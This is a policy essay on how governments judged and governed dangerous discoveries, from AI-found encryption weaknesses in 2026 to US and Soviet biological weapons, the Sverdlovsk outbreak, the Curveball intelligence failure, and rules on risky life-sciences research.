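These figures date from before AI systems could find serious flaws on their own. In July 2025 Google announced that its AI agent Big Sleep had used clues gathered by the company's analysts to find a flaw in the database program SQLite that only attackers had known about. In June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand warned that AI would transform both attack and defence. "The timeline is not years, it is months," they wrote in a statement quoted by CyberScoop.

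Faster discovery should usually favour repair, because a flaw that stays secret for one year is worth less than one that stays secret for twelve, and an agency with good AI can more easily replace a flaw it loses. The security researcher Dan Geer raised an objection in 2014 that weakens this argument. If software contains so many flaws that two searchers rarely find the same one, reporting a flaw will rarely take away one that someone else has found. AI could find thousands more flaws without making such overlap more likely, but if everyone uses similar models, they may well look in the same places.

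Disclosure can also help attackers, who can study a repair to find the flaw it fixed and then attack anyone who hasn't installed it. AI is shortening the time between finding a flaw and exploiting it, according to the same agencies' statement, as summarised by ExecutiveGov. The case for repair is therefore strongest for phones and browsers that update themselves, and weaker for factory equipment that owners seldom update.

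### The encryption warning of December 2026

In late 2026 AI companies found weaknesses in encryption itself, which no single maker can repair with a software update. Governments were already replacing some older methods, including RSA, because a sufficiently powerful quantum computer could break them. Since 2024 NIST has published "post-quantum" standards that rely on different mathematics. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reported that in June 2026 President Trump ordered agencies to move their most important systems to new ways of exchanging keys by 2030 and new digital signatures by 2031.

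On 2 December the NSA told the owners of the government's most sensitive systems to speed up immediately. It said AI companies had disclosed discoveries that "impact the security of some cryptographic systems currently in use", and called these, together with quantum computing, "a significant threat". It also warned that adversaries were already collecting encrypted messages to read later. It told owners to list the vulnerable encryption they used and to prioritize software built into devices, which may be impossible to change after purchase.

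The same day, the NSA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the White House cyber office stated jointly that the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". The two statements are compatible, though many readers found them hard to reconcile. A weakness that nobody can exploit this year still matters if a message must stay secret for twenty years.

The agencies did not name the companies or the affected encryption. The NSA's guidance told operators to remove several unapproved methods, but according to Matishak and Martin, it did not describe any of them as broken. The guidance also suggested RSA with 3,072-bit keys as a stopgap for systems that could not yet change, so the agency probably did not expect RSA to be broken soon.

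Three days later, in a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) confirmed that researchers at the two companies had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. The companies had reported them to the government and would not publish their methods. They also planned to finish moving their own systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than previously planned. Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technical officer of Britain's NCSC, told the *Financial Times* that the discovery was new and valid but not an immediate threat (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*).

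Rumours spread that AI had broken RSA or was about to settle P versus NP, the question of whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose answers they can quickly check. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) reported in *The world is not ending* that Bitcoin plunged and cybersecurity shares soared. Some of the confusion came from a separate announcement on 30 November, in which Anthropic described a theoretical attack on two post-quantum standards. Independent cryptographers judged that attack impractical, and the companies later said it was unrelated to the weaknesses behind the NSA's warning. Experts told Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, that there was no evidence AI had cracked modern encryption.

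Other reports rest on unnamed sources. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported that the companies had told officials they had not broken the encryption but plausibly could with enough computing power. The *New York Times* reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and confine any further work to a small team that coordinates with the agency, according to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026). Reuters reported that the NSA was considering limits on such research, according to *NSA Weighs Limits on AI Cryptography Research* (Abdullahi, 2026). On 8 December, *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the NSA would not say whether it had asked for a pause.

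### When a company makes the discovery

The Equities Review Board can decide what government agencies do with a flaw, but it has no authority over a company that finds one. Its charter covers flaws the government learns about as well as those it discovers, so the board could in principle have considered Anthropic's and OpenAI's findings, but a vote for secrecy would not have stopped the companies from publishing. The companies consulted officials on what to reveal and when, which gave the government influence without the board's deadlines, votes or annual reviews.

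The result resembled one of the charter's middle options, because owners learned how to protect themselves without learning what the weakness was. This is sensible when a replacement is ready but will take years to install. Publishing the method would have helped attackers at once, while most defenders were still listing their equipment.

A pause in research is harder to defend. The best argument for one is that China might steal the companies' work, which VandeHei reported that intelligence officials fear. A pause would also give owners more time to change their systems. But other countries have AI laboratories too, and the joint statement cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) also called it unwise to tell the companies to stop. Soghoian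 wanted the government to brief outside cryptographers and let them talk, and wanted NIST to speak for the government on encryption instead of the NSA.

The NSA has its own interest in whether the weaknesses are kept or repaired, because it could use them to read foreign messages. If the reported plan went ahead, the people still studying them would be working closely with the agency. No public evidence shows that the NSA has used the weaknesses this way. Admiral Inman's voluntary reviews in the 1980s raised a similar concern, but researchers were then scattered across many universities. Today an agency can reach much of the field by calling a few companies, so restraint is easier to arrange and fewer informed outsiders are left to question it.

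The companies have mixed motives too. A dramatic discovery advertises their models, while good relations with the government may bring contracts and fewer restrictions. American law does not generally require a company to report a weakness it finds in someone else's encryption, so the government's early warning depended on the companies' goodwill. Their statement does not make clear whether they found the same weaknesses. If they did, two independent discoveries within months would suggest a rediscovery rate far above either 2017 estimate, and such weaknesses would probably not stay secret for long.

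## Why did the United States give up biological weapons while the Soviet Union built more?

In November 1969 President Richard Nixon gave up biological weapons, which American scientists had spent about 25 years developing. Less than three years later the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning them, and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history.

The American programme began during the Second World War. Its main laboratories were at Fort Detrick in Maryland, and it later added a factory at Pine Bluff Arsenal in Arkansas. According to *Biological warfare*, in Issues in Science and Technology, the Army had stockpiled seven germs and toxins (poisons made by living things) by the late 1960s. Some were meant to kill and others to make people too ill to fight. The military also stored crop diseases that could starve an enemy.

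### The 1969 review

Public anger in the late 1960s was mostly about chemical weapons. In March 1968 about 6,000 sheep died near an Army test site in Utah, apparently from nerve gas, and American troops were using tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam. On 30 April 1969 Defense Secretary Melvin Laird told Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, that he was increasingly concerned about the chemical and biological programmes and the government's public position on them. In *National Security Study Memorandum 59*, Kissinger (1969) ordered a review by the agencies involved.

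The Pentagon was late with its contribution, and Kissinger extended the deadline by a month, according to the State Department's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*. In October, National Security Council staff summarised the results. They found "no comprehensive or coherent national policy" and gave senior officials four options for biological weapons. The government could keep a full arsenal, keep only incapacitating agents, do research for both attack and defence, or do research for defence alone. Laird's office recommended the last option, and every other agency except the Joint Chiefs of Staff agreed.

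The staff explained that germs take days to work, so retaliation with them would come too late. Nobody could reliably predict or confine their effects, and the weapons would add little in an all-out nuclear war. Allison's idea that officials defend what their posts give them fits the Joint Chiefs, but it doesn't fit Laird, who had asked for the review that led to his department losing a weapon.

Scientists outside the government mostly agreed with Laird's office. In July 1969, 29 scholars and former officials met in Massachusetts to discuss the subject. Slater, the president of the Salk Institute, reported to Kissinger that they thought biological agents added nothing to the nuclear deterrent (Slater, 1969). One participant, a former ambassador to the United Nations, had suggested that the United States renounce the weapons without waiting for a treaty. Nixon's science advisory committee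 also recommended giving them up.

Nixon announced his decision on 25 November. The National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969) renounced all biological warfare, required the Pentagon to plan the disposal of its stocks and limited further work to defence. It also replaced the term "chemical and biological warfare" with "Chemical Warfare Program" and "Biological Research Program".

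Minutes at the Nixon Library (2019) show that senior officials had asked in October for a clearer distinction between offensive and defensive research. The memorandum distinguished the two by purpose. It still allowed research into "offensive aspects" of germs if defenders needed the results, so the same experiment could be legal or forbidden depending on why someone did it.

The memorandum did not mention toxins, and officials soon disagreed about whether they counted as chemical or biological weapons. Toxins cannot reproduce or spread from person to person, but making them often involves growing bacteria. Nixon renounced toxin weapons too in February 1970. Statecraft's *How to Ban Biological Weapons* credits this decision to one man, the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, who had sent Kissinger a paper on toxins in January. That probably gives him too much credit, since many senior scientists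 had objected to toxin weapons and the *Washington Post* had ridiculed the idea of keeping them.

### Meselson's argument

Meselson made the most ambitious case for renunciation, beginning with deterrence. He argued that if an enemy attacked the United States with germs, days would pass before people began to die, and the country would retaliate with its undamaged nuclear missiles. According to *Behind the Nixon Policy for Chemical and Biological Warfare*, he told senators in April 1969 that such an attack on a nuclear power would be "absolutely lunatic". But he thought biological weapons had advantages for small or poor countries without nuclear weapons.

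The United States also had much to lose if cheap weapons of mass killing spread. Meselson (1970), in *What Policy for Toxins?*, pointed out that American forces were using thousands of tons of munitions a day in Vietnam, which very few countries could afford. A weapon that covered large areas at low cost would reduce that advantage. The United States would therefore be better off if no country had such weapons, including itself. American research would show other countries how to make them, and would let people there who favored these weapons argue that the United States was already working on them.

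The weakest part of the argument for giving up biological weapons is the assumption that American restraint would discourage other countries from building them. Someone could accept the rest and still want to keep some weapons in case a rival cheated. Meselson answered that keeping them would offer little protection, because nuclear weapons already deterred an attack and the military had little use for germs or toxins in retaliation.

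### Did the argument persuade Nixon?

The October summary hardly used Meselson's argument. It mentioned that germ weapons were relatively cheap and that almost any industrial country could make them, but it based its case on their doubtful military value and serious political drawbacks. Nixon's public statement stressed their "massive, unpredictable, and potentially uncontrollable consequences". Meselson made the point about American wealth most fully in January 1970, so it could have had more influence on the decision on toxins than on the main one.

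Doubts about the weapons' military value are a better explanation, although not everyone shared them. Meselson told senators that nobody could say whether an anthrax bomb would work, but trials in the Pacific during the 1960s had convinced some Army scientists that germ weapons would work. The programme was beginning to produce usable weapons, and the Joint Chiefs wanted to keep it.

Public protest helps explain why the review happened in 1969, but not why Nixon gave up biological weapons in particular. The protests were mainly about nerve gas, tear gas and herbicides, and he kept all three. The military had uses for them. Tear gas was in regular use in Vietnam, and planners thought nerve gas would force Soviet troops in Europe to fight in clumsy protective suits. The military had no comparable use for biological weapons, so they were much easier to give up.

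Even so, Kissinger told Meselson by telephone on the evening of the announcement that the decision had not been easy bureaucratically, and that acting quietly had made it hard for opponents to organise. Neither Kissinger nor Nixon mentioned the decision in their memoirs, according to the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents.

### A treaty without inspections

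The Biological Weapons Convention, based on a British proposal of 1969, opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in 1975. It bans germs and toxins whose type or quantity has no peaceful justification, along with weapons designed to deliver them. It does not provide for inspections. A country that suspects cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. American officials accepted these terms partly because they thought a country that cheated would gain little.

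In the early 1970s the Soviet government set up Biopreparat, which looked like a civilian organisation for making drugs and vaccines, but many of its institutes worked on weapons for the military. Ken Alibek, a former deputy director of Biopreparat who moved to the United States in 1992, said it had employed more than 30,000 people at its peak. *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001) reports that a single site at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, could produce an estimated 300 tons of anthrax spores in 220 days.

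By Meselson's reasoning, the Soviet Union should not have wanted biological weapons, because it had nuclear ones. It may have built them partly because its officials did not believe Nixon. Alibek wrote in his memoir, *Biohazard* (1999), that he and his colleagues assumed the American renunciation was a fraud. Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat, argued in 2000 that the FBI had encouraged this belief by using double agents to feed Soviet intelligence false reports that secret work was continuing.

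Mistrust probably explains only part of the Soviet programme's size. The institutes also had jobs and budgets to protect, and their directors, unlike Laird, did not face Senate hearings or a free press.

### The Sverdlovsk outbreak

In April 1979 an anthrax outbreak killed at least 68 people in Sverdlovsk, an industrial city in the Urals. Spores had escaped from a military site called Compound 19 after maintenance workers failed to replace a filter. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. According to Scientific American's *Time to Worry about Anthrax Again*, the military did not tell even the local health authorities, who might have saved more lives if they had known what had happened.

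The first report in the West appeared that October in a Russian émigré newspaper in Frankfurt. The CIA initially thought the evidence was too weak to blame a weapons accident. Analysts then went back to satellite images and intercepted messages from the spring, and found signs of roadblocks, decontamination trucks and a visit by the Soviet defence minister.

In March 1980 the American Weapon and Space Systems Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Community Assessment of Disease Outbreak in Sverdlovsk* reported a "high probability" that the site still had an active weapons programme, partly because the number of victims suggested more anthrax than peaceful work would need. The State Department agreed that weapons stocks were involved but thought there was too little evidence of current production.

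Scientific American says Western analysts had "completely missed" Soviet production before news of the outbreak leaked. The 1980 assessment describes the site as long suspected of weapons research, but analysts knew very little about the civilian institutes.

The CIA asked Meselson to examine the evidence. Analysts believed that some victims had inhaled spores and others had later eaten infected meat, but he saw no evidence of the intestinal form of the disease, so he doubted the agency's sources. An American professor who had been living in the city had noticed nothing unusual. The Reagan administration also accused Soviet allies of using a toxin called "yellow rain" in Southeast Asia. Investigators could not substantiate that charge, which gave scientists another reason for doubt. In 1988 Soviet doctors brought autopsy data to the United States, and Meselson called the meat explanation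 "completely plausible".

He was wrong. In February 1992 President Boris Yeltsin, who had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk in 1979, admitted to President George H. W. Bush that a military accident had caused the outbreak. Meselson led a team to the city that June, where autopsy slides showed that victims had inhaled anthrax. The team's paper, *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* (1994), found that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow zone downwind of the site, and that livestock had died farther along the same line. The intelligence analysts had been right about the accident, but they had attributed the later deaths to infected meat because they did not realise that inhaled anthrax can take weeks to cause symptoms.

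People still disagreed about how much anthrax had escaped. Meselson's team estimated between a few milligrams and a gram, while American weapons veterans thought it must have been pounds. The amount mattered under the treaty because a gram could have come from defensive research. Alibek later said the site had produced anthrax on an industrial scale.

Vladimir Pasechnik, the head of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, gave the first detailed account of the wider programme after he defected to Britain in October 1989. Wampler and Blanton conclude that even the Reagan administration's accusations had understated the problem. A weapons laboratory can look like a vaccine laboratory in satellite images. American officials had also decided in 1969 that biological weapons had little value, and they wrote in a summary that year that they knew of no country that considered them important to its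 security. These views probably made it harder to imagine that the Soviet Union was investing so heavily in them.

### Defensive work that looked offensive

On 4 September 2001, *U.S. Germ Warfare Research Pushes Treaty Limits* (Miller, Engelberg and Broad, 2001) revealed several secret American projects, most begun under President Clinton. The CIA had built and tested a model of a Soviet germ bomb, without live germs. A Pentagon team had built a small germ factory in Nevada from commercial equipment and used it to make harmless bacteria, to learn whether terrorists could do the same. The Defense Intelligence Agency was planning to make a modified strain of anthrax that Russian scientists had described in 1997, to test the American vaccine against it.

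Critics said the projects would look to another government like the beginnings of an arsenal. According to the Acronym Institute (2001), a Russian official said that producing the new strain would violate the convention. Rosenberg and Leitenberg (2001) argued against the projects in *Who's Afraid of a Germ Warfare Treaty?*, published in the *Los Angeles Times*. The United States had also rejected a proposed system for enforcing the convention only weeks earlier. Even so, Brugger (2001), in *International Reaction to Secret U.S. Bio-Weapons Research Muted*, found that foreign governments said little about the revelations.

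The White House replied that the work was purely defensive and complied with the treaty, according to RFE/RL (2001). A Pentagon spokeswoman said the United States had asked Russia for a sample of the modified anthrax but had not received one. In DVIDS's *DIA Hopes to Grow Anthrax Variant to Test Vaccine*, she added that scientific work on the strain had not begun and that officials were still looking into legal approval and briefings for Congress. The claim that the work was defensive is a good argument for the anthrax project, because the only way to be sure a vaccine works against a strain is to test it. It is less convincing for the bomb, since the treaty's exception for protective work covers germs but not the weapons that deliver them.

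GMWatch's *Pentagon planning GE anthrax superbug* (2001), reprinted from *The Times* of London, reports that CIA lawyers had approved the research but other officials disagreed. White House officials said the National Security Council and the relevant congressional committees knew about the programme, according to Infection Control Today's *US Government Admits to Defensive Germ Research* (2001). But Miller and colleagues reported that even the Clinton White House had not known its full extent.

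In 1969 Nixon tried to set up a regular check on the chemical and biological programs by ordering the Under Secretaries Committee, a group of senior officials from several departments, to review them every year. Irwin (1971), in *Annual Review of United States Chemical Warfare and Biological Research Programs*, told the president that the committee would keep monitoring the work. In 1975 a Senate investigation found that CIA employees had kept about 11 grams of shellfish toxin despite Nixon's order to destroy such stocks. President Carter abolished the committee in 1977.

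There is no public evidence that the projects disclosed in 2001 were meant to produce weapons for use. But only American officials with security clearance could check the projects' purpose, and their approval could not reassure a foreign government. Meselson had warned in 1970 that secret work in biological laboratories would reduce the benefits of renunciation. Since 1987 members of the convention have exchanged annual declarations about their defensive research, but critics complained that the United States had left these projects out. Openness had helped in December 1991, when Alibek toured former American weapons sites with a Soviet delegation and was persuaded by what he saw that the United States had ended its programme.

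## How well did agencies judge the danger from biological research?

American security agencies paid little attention to ordinary biological research until 2001, when letters containing anthrax killed five people. Health officials had been writing safety rules for biologists since the 1970s, but those rules covered accidents rather than deliberate harm. Since 2001, the agencies' analysts have made one disastrous mistake, judging that Iraq had biological weapons, and have published warnings too vague to check.

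### Asilomar

In the early 1970s biologists learned to make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different species, and to copy it inside bacteria. Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to put DNA from a virus suspected of causing cancer into *E. coli*, a bacterium common in the human gut. A worried colleague telephoned him in 1971, and some months later Berg gave up the experiment. In July 1974 he and other leading biologists asked everyone in the field to pause such work until they understood the risks. Everyone observed the pause, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

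About 150 scientists met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, to decide whether to resume research with recombinant DNA. They agreed that most of the work could resume if the precautions matched the estimated risk. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out four levels of precaution. At the lowest, scientists would wear laboratory coats and not eat at the bench. At the highest, they would work behind air locks and shower on the way out. Riskier experiments would also need weakened bacteria that could barely survive outside a laboratory, and scientists would put off the most dangerous experiments.

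The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for most of the research, turned these ideas into guidelines in July 1976. Congress passed no law, but the NIH could withhold money from anyone who ignored the guidelines. Scientists and health officials were treating recombinant DNA as a hazard in itself, although some of their knowledge of containment came from the weapons programme. *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* describes the first meeting of American biosafety specialists, in 1955, as a classified gathering of military staff at Fort Detrick.

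The organisers of the Asilomar meeting deliberately kept weapons off the agenda. In his opening remarks, David Baltimore of MIT called recombinant DNA "possibly the most potent technology for biological warfare", then said the meeting was not designed to deal with that question. *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* (Cobb, 2025) describes how one working group wanted the final statement to call for a treaty against altering microbes for any military purpose, but the organisers dropped the passage. Berg offered a compromise, that some experiments were too dangerous to do with the containment then available, which addressed equipment rather than people's intentions.

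Baltimore's explanation was that the participants disagreed, and some regarded any outright ban as an attack on free inquiry. The South Seattle Emerald's *Scientists Came Together to Set Biosafety Standards at Asilomar* (2025), which summarises an article in *Nature*, reports that the organisers also feared talk of germ warfare would cause alarm, and pointed out that the Biological Weapons Convention already covered it. But the historian Susan Wright, quoted in the advocacy newsletter Biosafety Now, thinks the meeting existed to support a decision the NIH had already made in favour of voluntary controls, and that questions about military and industrial uses would have got in the way.

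The treaty was a poor reason for leaving the subject out. The Soviet Union had already started a secret programme to make weapons with recombinant DNA, and the three Soviet scientists at Asilomar hid their connection with germ warfare. A stronger statement would hardly have stopped the programme, but the omission meant that the people who wrote the American rules had no duty to consider misuse. They handled the risk of accidents well, starting with cautious guidelines and relaxing them within a few years as experience showed that the risk was small.

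### The anthrax letters

Intelligence analysts were writing about biological terrorism before the attacks of 2001. On 2 January that year, in a memorandum for the Senate intelligence committee, the CIA (2001) judged that even a group without state support could probably build a crude device for "causing some limited casualties and creating panic". That was a fair description of what happened in the autumn, when someone posted anthrax spores to news organisations and two senators. The first envelopes were postmarked 18 September, a week after the attacks on New York and Washington. Five people died and 17 others fell ill.

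Officials and legislators now treated biology as a rival's weapon. An October 2001 law barred certain people from possessing the most dangerous germs and toxins, known as select agents. A June 2002 law required every laboratory that held them to register with the government and send its staff's names to the FBI for checks. Annual spending on civilian defence against germs rose from less than $1 billion to several billion within a few years. Securitization theory fits this episode better than it fits the earlier ones, because a frightening event and a receptive audience led directly to new powers and money.

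Some officials at first suspected that al-Qaeda or Iraq had sent the anthrax letters of 2001. The FBI eventually traced the spores to a flask at the Army's infectious disease institute at Fort Detrick, where defensive research had continued after Nixon gave up biological weapons. Bruce Ivins, the scientist in charge of the flask, had worked on anthrax vaccines for about 20 years and had helped the FBI examine one of the letters. He killed himself in July 2008, as prosecutors prepared to charge him. In 2010 the Justice Department closed the case and concluded that he had acted alone.

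No court tested that conclusion. The FBI had earlier pursued another scientist, Steven Hatfill, and the government paid him a $5.8 million settlement. A National Research Council committee reported in 2011 that the scientific evidence was consistent with the flask as the source but could not prove it. In 2014 congressional auditors found weaknesses in how the FBI had validated its genetic tests. More than 100 people, including some at other laboratories, had access to the flask or to samples from it. The evidence that the anthrax came from an American laboratory is therefore considerably stronger than the evidence that Ivins sent it.

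If the FBI was right that the attack came from inside the government's defensive programme, the government responded by paying many more people to handle the same germs. The registration law applied to Army laboratories, but when the institute at Fort Detrick stopped most of its work in 2009 to count its stocks, staff found more than 9,000 vials that were not in its records.

### Curveball

While the FBI was searching for the sender, other agencies were building a case against Iraq. Between January 2000 and September 2001, the Defense Intelligence Agency circulated almost 100 reports from an Iraqi defector, a chemical engineer code-named Curveball. He claimed that Iraq was making germ weapons in mobile laboratories to avoid detection. UN inspectors had left the country in 1998, so American agencies badly wanted sources. German intelligence controlled Curveball and passed on his claims, but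 the CIA never had access to him, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a ‘Curveball’*.

In the late 1990s, analysts wrote that Iraq could have biological weapons. In October 2002, the agencies stated in a joint estimate that Iraq did have them, and that its programme was larger and more advanced than before the 1991 Gulf War. A later inquiry, quoted on the website 911plus, found that reports of mobile laboratories were instrumental in this change, and that they came mainly from an Iraqi informant code-named Curveball. In February 2003, a month before the United States invaded Iraq, Secretary of State Colin Powell presented the claim to the UN Security Council, also relying mainly on Curveball, according to the National Security Archive.

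Curveball had made up his account of mobile germ laboratories. American search teams in Iraq found no such laboratories and no germ weapons. In May 2003 the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency described two captured trailers as germ factories, but the search teams later concluded that the trailers had almost certainly made hydrogen for weather balloons.

In February 2004, President George W. Bush appointed a commission led by the former senator Charles Robb and the judge Laurence Silberman. The following March, the WMD Commission (2005) told him that the agencies had been "dead wrong in almost all of [their] pre-war judgments" about Iraqi weapons, as the Arms Control Association reported. On germ weapons, it found that the Defense Intelligence Agency had not tried to check Curveball's story. Signs of trouble had appeared well before the October 2002 estimate, but analysts resisted them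 because they were "unduly wedded to a source" who supported what they already believed, according to excerpts in OnTheIssues' *Report of the Commission on Intelligence on WMDs*.

The analysts had some reason for their belief. Iraq had hidden a real germ weapons programme from inspectors until 1995, and the Soviet Union had hidden a far larger one. A mobile laboratory would also leave little for a satellite to photograph, so the lack of other evidence could look like successful concealment. But the analysts did not test the idea. The commission wrote that the analysts had replicated the laboratories, but the arms-control scholar Milton Leitenberg investigated and concluded that they had only made drawings, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

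The commission found no evidence that politicians had pressed analysts to change their conclusions before the war. But it reported that in late 2003 a CIA analyst who had come to doubt Curveball argued for admitting the mistake. His office director accused him of "making waves", and he had to leave the CIA's weapons analysis centre (Carnegie Endowment, 2005). The prewar error seems to have come from habit and expectation, as Eden's theory would predict, but by late 2003 managers also had their own reputations to protect.

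### Two warnings about the future

In November 2003, while the search for weapons in Iraq continued, the CIA's *The Darker Bioweapons Future* (2003) described a danger that might not exist yet. It said that engineered germs could have effects "worse than any disease known to man", and that the usual ways of monitoring weapons programmes might fail because the necessary knowledge was spreading so widely. It relied on the opinions of outside scientists at a workshop that January, which the agency summarised in two pages, according to Secrecy News' *CIA Looks at the Future of Bioweapons* (2003).

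The warning about monitoring was sensible, since analysts had already missed most of the Soviet programme. But the paper gave no probabilities or dates, so nobody can say whether its larger claim was right. It did encourage intelligence agencies and biologists to work more closely together. A subcommittee of the House Committee on Homeland Security held hearings on the subject, published as *Bioscience and the Intelligence Community*, and the director of national intelligence later set up a panel of biologists with security clearances.

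In February 2016 James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, gave Congress the agencies' annual worldwide threat assessment. He listed gene editing, which means changing an organism's DNA at chosen points, under weapons of mass destruction, along with North Korea's nuclear tests and Syria's chemical arms. He wrote that research in countries with different regulatory or ethical standards probably increased the risk of harmful biological agents or products. He cited the technology's low cost, wide distribution and rapid development, but did not name a weapons programme, group or incident.

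Clapper's 2016 warning about gene editing surprised many biologists, because the technique was at most one step towards a weapon. No new federal restriction followed. The next year the Pentagon's research agency announced $65 million for ways to control or reverse gene editing, treating it partly as something to master. The most notorious misuse since then came in 2018, when the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of babies whose genes he had edited as embryos. The case bore out Clapper's concern about ethical standards but did not involve weapons.

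### How much skill does a weapon take?

Kathleen Vogel, in *Phantom Menace or Looming Danger?* (2013), and Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), argue that analysts making such assessments tend to overrate equipment and published papers, which are easy to count, and underrate tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn from one another in the lab and can't fully write down. By this reasoning, reading a paper that describes how to make a virus is not enough to be able to make one. Vogel studied the American team that built a poliovirus from synthetic DNA in 2002 and found that the work depended on techniques that even trained visitors had trouble repeating.

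Past cases support the view that making biological weapons takes hands-on experience as well as written instructions. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo had money, laboratories and trained scientists, but its attacks with anthrax and botulinum toxin in the early 1990s failed. Its later nerve gas attacks did kill people. When Soviet officials set up anthrax production at Stepnogorsk, the staff had written procedures and help from experienced colleagues from other sites, but still needed years to make it work. The 2001 anthrax letters also fit this view if Bruce Ivins sent them, because he had worked with anthrax for years at a US Army laboratory.

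The examples are biased, since a group that succeeded in secret would not appear among them. The Soviet case also shows that a patient enough government can overcome the difficulty. And the argument depends on how people learn, which may be changing. Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey argued in a 2025 RAND paper that analysts relied too heavily on tacit knowledge as a barrier, because AI models can now put into words much of what experts supposedly can't explain.

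Tests of practical knowledge support them. In April 2025 the research group SecureBio and its partners published questions about problems in virology laboratories, chosen because the answers are hard to find online. Expert virologists scored about 22 per cent on questions in their own specialities, and OpenAI's o3 model scored about 44 per cent. In a study published in early 2026, novices with AI models were about four times as accurate on biology questions and computer tasks as novices with only the internet.

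Laboratory work has given a different result. In the summer of 2025, the research organisation Active Site randomly divided 153 novices into two groups and had them attempt basic virology tasks over eight weeks. One group could use AI models and the other only the internet. About 5 per cent of the AI group completed the core tasks, compared with about 7 per cent of the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, which suggests a modest benefit, but the trial was too small to confirm it.

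The Active Site trial is the best direct evidence on hands-on skill, and it supports Vogel and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley. But the participants used models from mid-2025, and those of late 2026 are far more capable. Robots may also reduce the skill people need. In February 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo reported that GPT-5 had planned more than 36,000 reactions in an automated laboratory and cut the cost of making a protein by 40 per cent. Specialists had built and stocked that laboratory, so the experiment shows what AI can do for a well-equipped organisation but little about what it can do for a lone amateur. None of the assessments of 2002, 2003 and 2016 rested on a test of what people could do. Agencies could settle more of this question by repeating the Active Site trial with each new generation of models.

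### From bird flu to a funding ban

The government's rules for risky research grew out of a dispute over two papers. By 2011, Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin had each altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. The NIH helped pay for both projects. That December, a federal advisory board asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to leave out the methods. The board reversed itself in March 2012 after reading revised versions, voting 12 to 6 in Fouchier's case, and both papers appeared in full.

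The board had seen the research only after the scientists had finished it, when the choice was between publishing and censoring. Later policies moved the review earlier. From March 2012 federal agencies had to examine work they funded on 15 dangerous germs and toxins, and a 2014 policy gave universities part of the job. After several laboratory accidents, the government paused funding for some flu and coronavirus experiments in 2014. It lifted the pause in 2017 under a new framework that required the health department to review experiments likely to make a germ capable of causing a pandemic, but the department reviewed only a handful.

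The *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2024) combined these rules and was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order that suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning experiments that make a germ more harmful or easier to spread. The order gave officials 120 days to revise or replace the 2024 policy, but they took more than a year.

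The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, is dated 20 July 2026. It applies to any germ or toxin rather than only those on a fixed list, and it bans federal money for research that could seriously harm society by producing any of seven results. These include making a germ spread more easily, helping it resist treatment and recreating an extinct one.

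Suppose a university scientist wants to study how a virus might escape a vaccine. The scientist must state in writing whether the work could produce one of the seven results. If it could, a university committee of at least five people helps weigh the risks and benefits. If an agency wants to fund the project, one national review body then has about 90 days to judge whether the work falls under the ban and advise the agency. A scientist or university that breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years.

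Some scientists who wanted tighter control dislike the policy's wording. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long called for stricter rules, said the policy could turn out too loose or too strict, according to the Chinese news site Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University thought it was meant to frighten people away from infectious disease research. About half of the 40 projects that officials had paused in 2025 concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. In July 2026 NIH told scientists in *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) that paused work would stay paused until the agency issued its own instructions. The policy set deadlines of mid-October for creating the review body and mid-November for issuing guidance to universities.

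### Who the rules cover

The July 2026 policy binds scientists, institutions and agencies that receive or spend federal money on life sciences. A university with federal grants must also report risky work that someone else pays for. A company with no federal money is only "strongly encouraged" to follow the rules, and officials acknowledge that they need a new law to stop such research everywhere. The select agent law binds private laboratories, but only if they hold listed germs or toxins. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, the government's new policy on checking orders for synthetic DNA also covers only federally funded science.

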